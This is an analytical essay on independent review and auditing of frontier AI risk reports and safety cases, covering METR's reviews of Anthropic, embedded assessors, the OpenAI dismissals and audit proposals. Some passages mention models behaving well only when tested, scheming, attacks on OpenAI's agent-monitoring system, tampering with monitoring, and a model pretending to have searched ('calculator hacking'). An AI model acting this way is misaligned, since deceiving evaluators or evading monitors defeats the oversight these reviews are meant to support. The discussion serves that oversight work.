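METR has mostly disputed Anthropic's reasoning, not its conclusion that the risk was low. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning too weak in several places. It disagreed most with Anthropic about how well the company's tests could detect a model with bad aims. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, in which case a good result is little evidence that its aims are good.

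In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every place where this confidential material influenced its judgement.

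Anthropic planned to change the report in response to METR's review. METR (2026) published the original review together with an updated one that anticipated the changes, and added an appendix on the differences between the two. Outsiders can see what METR first objected to and which objections would remain after the changes, which is unusually helpful. If a developer fixes a report before anyone else reads the criticism, the public sees only the stronger argument and cannot tell how much the criticism improved it.

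The two reviews of the August report differed greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge what Anthropic had written but could not look for evidence it had left out. METR had much more information when it examined the section on automated research, because it was also studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

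METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Much of this dispute seems to depend on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The public version of the August report stated that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty. It put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

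According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate that the factor was 1.97 by one of the company's main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR seems to be right about this. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 10 per cent, for example, the chance that the true figure is above 2 would be about 44 per cent. Anthropic had reasons to think the estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but someone who reads "not yet" will probably not imagine anything close to even odds. The sentence may well have been true, but it was more reassuring than the evidence behind it. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company wanted to reassure people or just shortened a complicated passage.

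The choice matters because a small difference in wording can decide whether a model counts as crossing a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports a more cautious practice, in which OpenAI treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that standard, Anthropic's private estimate would have been enough to count the model as crossing.

METR's own findings for a later date support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. This does not show that the August report was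 wrong about July. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the findings.

### Evidence that only the reviewer sees

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

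This is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could be dangerous, but it is also commercially convenient, and readers cannot check how often each motive applied. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

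The reader of such an assessment has to rely on METR much as the reader of a risk report relies on Anthropic. That is still an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the models. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it. Another team might have reached a different conclusion, but no other team has access to the evidence.

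### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team of six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems, and it compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators station in banks. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

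OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

| Arrangement | What the assessors see | What the developer can do to their text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 at Anthropic, September | Answers, test scores, an interview, and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it, subject to METR's approval |
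| METR's misalignment review at Anthropic, October | The internal risk report | Redact any part, or veto publication |
| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redact anything not already public |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, from October | Much of what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Four assessors embedded at OpenAI, from November | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

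Knowing a developer's formal powers over a review is not enough to know how it uses them. Anthropic could have blocked the misalignment review, yet it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. It had no veto over METR's conclusions about acceleration but removed most of the best evidence for them. An unused veto can still do harm, because a reviewer may soften a criticism in advance, and readers can't tell from the published text that this happened.

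Payment is probably less of a problem here than it was for the factory auditors in Gujarat. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic now says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it does not need a developer's fee to survive.

METR still needs access, which the developer can grant or refuse. The comparison with bank examiners is weakest here, because examiners work for the state and a bank cannot choose them or send them away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI picked their assessors. A reviewer who depends on an invitation has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even without being paid. METR works at both companies, which lets it compare them, but any blind spot it has will affect both.

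URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of work that METR published in May, describes an assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The developers could request redactions or withdraw without an announcement, so readers of such a study cannot assume that a missing company was never involved.

Embedded assessors can test a developer's safeguards directly, which someone who only reads documents cannot do. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Reviewers can now check a safety case that relies on this monitoring against demonstrated vulnerabilities, which is far more useful than a general doubt about monitoring.

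### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and the company Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

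The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and advisory groups. They say they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required, and they deny leaking to the press. In their account, the company was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says senior people at OpenAI knew and supported this. According to the letter, Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, asked without success for someone to remove the access, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Korbak also said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR.

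Both accounts could be partly true. Employees can break a rule on confidential information while doing work their managers asked for, especially if the rule is new or unclear. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether that happened, because the details that would settle it are confidential.

The researchers also worry more broadly that the people who remain will be afraid to disagree or to talk frankly with outside experts, which could happen even if the dismissals were justified. An employee asked to write a dissent report needs to know which facts they may use and whom they may consult, and the letter asks OpenAI to set out those limits clearly. The effect of this fear would be hard to observe, because a dissent report that omits its author's most serious doubt looks like any other.

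One of their more specific fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and the company included METR among its embedded assessors a month later.

Under its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI has a formal channel for complaints about breaches of law and intentional violations of company policy on AI safety. It treats retaliation as misconduct and invites staff to report things they are unsure about. But a safety case can be unsound without anyone breaking a rule. The engineer who copied the train's hazard list from an earlier model committed no misconduct, and a colleague who noticed would need a way to dispute the argument without accusing anyone. The dissent report could provide that, if people trust it.

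Staff can also raise concerns by resigning publicly. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit shortly before the dismissals and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants. A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but the company also loses an internal critic who knew the system.

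### Duties to publish and duties to face challenge

Laws and public commitments mostly oblige developers to explain themselves. Far fewer oblige them to let someone else attack the explanation.

| Rule or pledge | What the developer has to produce | Who outside the company has to examine it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework for handling catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model | Nobody in particular |
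| EU Code of Practice | A justification for accepting a model's risks | The EU's AI Office receives it, and outside evaluators test many of the models |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, with minimum standards to follow | An auditor or evaluator that the developer hires |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. The law requires these companies to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any. It also protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to colleagues able to deal with it. This protection doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

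The EU Code comes closest to requiring a safety case. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's framework for meeting the Code commits it to document why a model's risks are acceptable and foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that takes this seriously has to write down some of its own defeaters. OpenAI consults external experts on the justification "as available and appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion.

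The Code also asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their models. It exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and companies that search for qualified evaluators and find none. Testing a model is different from reviewing the argument that it is safe. In the DeepMind review, for example, the weakest premise was about how well companies oversee their employees, and testing the model could not have exposed that weakness.

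Companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. It includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Until then, each company and its auditor will largely have to decide what the audit should cover.

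An auditor could meet the deadline by checking that a company followed its own procedure, as Haddon-Cave found auditors of military safety cases did. OpenAI supports two California bills that might help: SB 813, on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors.

Even with better standards, auditors would still need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against its bank statements, but an auditor has no comparable evidence to confirm that a model's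 good behaviour will last.

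## Proposals for keeping AI safety cases from becoming advocacy

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a developer's safety case from becoming advocacy. Most would help with some causes of an unsound case but do little about others. For example, a rule that makes a careless author work harder may not stop an author who is hiding something. Few of the proposals have been tested, and a determined author could meet the formal requirements of most of them without making the case sounder.

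### Starting with hazards

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the engineering that normally comes with it. Their main complaint is that most work on AI safety cases concerns the release of a finished model, where the argument is roughly that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. They point out that in aviation a system is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want the case to start with development and stay in use until the developer retires the system. An AI developer would then have to explain, for instance, how it chose its training methods and what dangers it considered at the time.

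Feakins and colleagues also find too little systematic analysis of hazards. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) limits its framework to catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether goal misspecification, in which training gives a model the wrong aim, becomes a hazard only when it could kill thousands of people, and who decides.

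Some of the published arguments also have gaps in their reasoning. One claims that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and cites evidence for this, but it does not argue that the evidence is enough, a step that is not obvious enough to leave out.

Under their approach, a developer would identify hazards, eliminate those it can, make the others less likely or less severe, and record what remains. In their example, a model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The developer cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more.

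This would help most with cases that authors start too late or write with too little effort. A developer that looks for hazards before training can still change its plans easily, so it has less need for what Tim Kelly called an apologetic safety case. In its September guidelines, OpenAI moves in this direction by asking for a case before a training run continues.

An author could still comply just by filling in the forms. The Nimrod had a hazard log, a formal grading of risks and officials who accepted them, and none of these stopped the fatal hazard. Feakins and colleagues warn against such "paper safety", but their remedy is systematic risk management, which the Nimrod team also had on paper. The top-level goal in their sample GSN diagram is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the diagram supports this by examining two hazards. As with the train door, the argument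 holds only if the list of hazards is complete.

Feakins and colleagues argue that developers who ignore established techniques cannot justify their own safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in other industries. This is right, but Habli, a co-author, was also among the researchers who in 2021 called the evidence for that record "poor". Following established practice more closely is sensible, but nobody has shown that it will work. The paper illustrates its approach with published research, not with a real model's records.

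### Cases that nobody understands

A coherent safety case used to be a sign that somebody had thought hard about the system, because writing one took months. Language models are changing this. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) uses AI agents to write cases for compliance with an EU cybersecurity law, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using language models to review cases. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that AI-written cases could be difficult to tell from human ones, and tests whether software can tell them apart by their structure.

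If a model can write a coherent safety case in an afternoon for any system, safe or not, then coherence is almost no evidence that the system is safe. Some practitioners also say that writing a case themselves makes them think rigorously, and a company that delegates the writing to a model may lose that benefit.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, proposes assessing the decision-maker as well as the safety case. The method starts with an "understanding basis", which is an Assurance 2.0 case with some further analyses. The case's author lists the simplifications in the argument and explains why each is true enough for the decision. The author also compares the case with work in other fields and explains any surprising differences.

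Another of these analyses checks for "pathological coherence", where a case is coherent only because it leaves out awkward facts, smooths over disagreement or draws the system's boundary too narrowly. The original door case had this flaw because it assumed the train ran only on dry rails, though the omission was probably accidental.

The decision-maker then writes a "personal understanding statement", a small assurance case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show five abilities. Tests for the train door might look like this:

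| Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Reason | Which evidence shows that no single fault can start the door motor? |
| Explain | Tell a driver, in your own words, why the doors stay shut |
| Predict | What happens to the argument if the speed sensor is wrong? |
| Challenge | Suggest a way for a door to open that is not on the hazard list |
| Revise | What would have to change before the train could use a wetter line? |

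In other tests, the decision-maker defends the case without AI assistance or responds to a plausible but flawed AI-written argument. The statement also records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. The decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding but must justify doing so.

This would make it harder to approve a case without reading it, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod. It would do less to counter an author's bias, and nothing to stop an executive who understands the risk from signing anyway. A decision-maker could also rehearse the answers or defer to other people on difficult questions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raise the problem of deference themselves, imagining a chief executive who defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. The examiner's knowledge matters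 too, since someone who doesn't know that wheels can slide may not think to ask about the speed sensor.

A small team tried the method for twelve weeks, playing experts and decision-makers at the fictional robotics company. Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped build the case. When they compared the case with official British work on insider threats, they realized that they had not considered an AI that manipulates employees. They also replaced the decision to deploy the coding agent with a less critical decision to invest in more controls and evidence.

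The team devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody took them, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass understand the system better or make better decisions. The trial was also not independent, because Bloomfield, who developed the original method, was on the team.

### Four levels of audit

An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can miss a great deal, even when everyone involved understands the safety case well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

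| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with unredacted safety cases, some test logs and staff interviews | Careless practices and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
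| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

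Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if investment started soon.

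For a safety case, the biggest change comes at AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and so might well have missed BAE Systems' failure to mention its open hazards. An AAL-2 auditor would check most or all of the safety case directly, rerun a sample of the company's tests, and ask staff whether they follow the written policy. These checks would expose a careless author, and probably one who had picked only the favourable results.

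The company could still buy an AAL-1 audit of one system and advertise itself as audited, although stating the level should make this easier to spot. Brundage and colleagues require payment from someone other than the company only at AAL-3 and above, though they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters for routine audits too.

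Outside assessors have already worked at about AAL-1, but the lists of what each level could find are based on expert judgement, not on comparisons of audits. Several co-authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce that assess AI developers, so they know what access an assessor needs but also stand to benefit from more auditing.

### Stating in advance what would defeat the case

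An author who decides what a test means only after seeing the result can usually find a reassuring interpretation. Pre-registration guards against this by having researchers record their hypotheses, methods or thresholds beforehand. Psychologists and other social scientists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

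*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question on whether an evaluation's developers published a plan for it beforehand. *Reproducibility* (2025) supports compulsory pre-registration for AI research but acknowledges that it can lengthen projects and add stress.

The proposal closest to a rule for safety cases is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. A developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the risk. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the standard's invented example, a developer tells government institutes in Britain and the United States that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which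 is that testers get past the safeguards in at least 40 per cent of attempts.

A developer could satisfy this requirement by choosing thresholds that no likely result would reach. Read literally, the standard might even give full credit to a developer who admits registering nothing. STREAM also assesses only the quality of the reporting, not the tests behind it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models with the standard and found room for improvement in all of them. This comparison does not show whether following the standard leads to safer decisions.

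*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes calculating, before testing begins, which claims an evaluation is large enough to support. If a company plans to test only 500 prompts, for example, even a perfect result will not justify claiming a harm rate below 1 in 10,000. To make that claim with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 30,000 answers with no failures.

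OpenAI has tried a form of advance commitment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the data from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They also registered three hypotheses:

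| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The forecasts are more accurate than assuming that nothing has changed since the previous model | Not supported: better for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average |
| The forecasts are more accurate than estimates from prompts that had caused misbehaviour before | Narrowly supported (p = 0.047): better for 6 of 9 kinds |
| No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations | Consistent with the data: an audit found none |

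The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behavior, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search.

Williams and colleagues mention in the abstract that their method beat the estimates from difficult prompts, but not that it failed to beat the simpler assumption of no change. They reported the failure in the main text because they had registered both comparisons, and readers can see that they had set out to beat that assumption too. Without the registration, they could more easily have dropped the unfavourable comparison.

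But all three hypotheses were about the forecasts and the misbehaviour they covered, and none committed OpenAI to withholding GPT-5.4. Nobody seems to have tried the stronger rule yet, under which a developer states in advance which results would defeat its safety case.

### Reporting every evaluation

A commitment about one evaluation is worth much less if the developer ran five and mentions only that one, as the earlier calculation of selective reporting showed. STREAM addresses part of this problem by asking developers to report results under other important test conditions, such as different safeguards, or to admit that they did not test any. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking.

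Requiring developers to report every evaluation would go further, but this has not been tried either. Engineers run many informal checks while they build a model, so somebody would have to decide which ones count as evaluations. An author could dismiss an unwelcome result as a practice run or a software fault, perhaps sincerely. The rule would also have to cover how developers score their tests, because *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent safety finding or reverse it.

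Enforcing such a rule would take an auditor who can read the test logs, so it fits with AAL-2. Even then, it would reveal only the results of tests that were run. The train manufacturer did report all 600 of its attempts to open the door.

### Publishing a counter-case

Another proposal, made by Clymer and colleagues in 2024, is for officials to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats this suggestion as a remedy for safety cases that leave out important dangers, with a team of outside experts writing the risk case.

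Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This objection seems to confuse two ideas. Haddon-Cave recommended "Risk Case" as a new name for the safety case itself, not for an adversarial document written by outsiders, so the ministry's decision not to adopt his proposal is weak evidence against such a document.

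The closest thing to a trial of counter-cases is the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, which included three. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends counter-cases for finding new doubts and discussing those doubts with the developer. But this was one team working on one case, and nobody compared the counter-cases with an ordinary list of criticisms.

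Publishing a counter-case should help with conflicting incentives more than the other rules do, as long as the developer does not control its text. A developer that chose the opponent could pick a lenient one or provide very little information. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that the author's own team look for defeaters first, then colleagues who did not work on the case, then outsiders. The author revises the case after each round, which should remove many faults. As with METR's review of Anthropic's February report, publishing the pre-revision counter-case with the author's replies would let readers see what the criticism changed.

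### Disclosure instead of safety cases

AI safety researchers disagree about whether safety cases should be a priority. Some would prefer developers to publish their evidence and estimate the risks, without having to argue that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues discuss one such critic, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. His objection is close to Leveson's. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism mostly applies to the kind of AI safety case they also dislike.

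Disclosure also has a practical argument in its favour. A developer that cannot show a very capable model is safe enough may still release it, for fear of falling behind its competitors. If the only acceptable document is one that concludes the model is safe, the developer will probably write a bad one. In a risk report, it could admit to, say, a 3 per cent chance of disaster, and other people could then decide how to respond.

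It is also uncertain how well safety cases suit a scheming model, which, unlike a train door, might try to mislead the team testing it. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety and security cases have historically been separate, and that moving from one to the other is difficult in practice.

On the other side, Buhl and colleagues stress that the developer of a safety case has to explain why the relevant information is enough, not just collect it. If the train manufacturer had published only its three sets of test results, nobody would have had to claim that the list of hazards was complete. A brake engineer might still have noticed the problem, but other readers would have had no claim to question.

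Disclosure can also be advocacy. Anthropic's "factor of 2" sentence appeared in a risk report, so moving away from safety cases would not stop a developer from choosing the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions.

Disclosure works best for common kinds of misbehaviour, because people can compare a forecast with what happens after release. Outsiders may also be able to make their own forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from OpenAI's own recent data.

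Rare disasters are much harder to check for. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The developer therefore has to argue that such failures are unlikely, whether it calls the document a safety case or a risk report.
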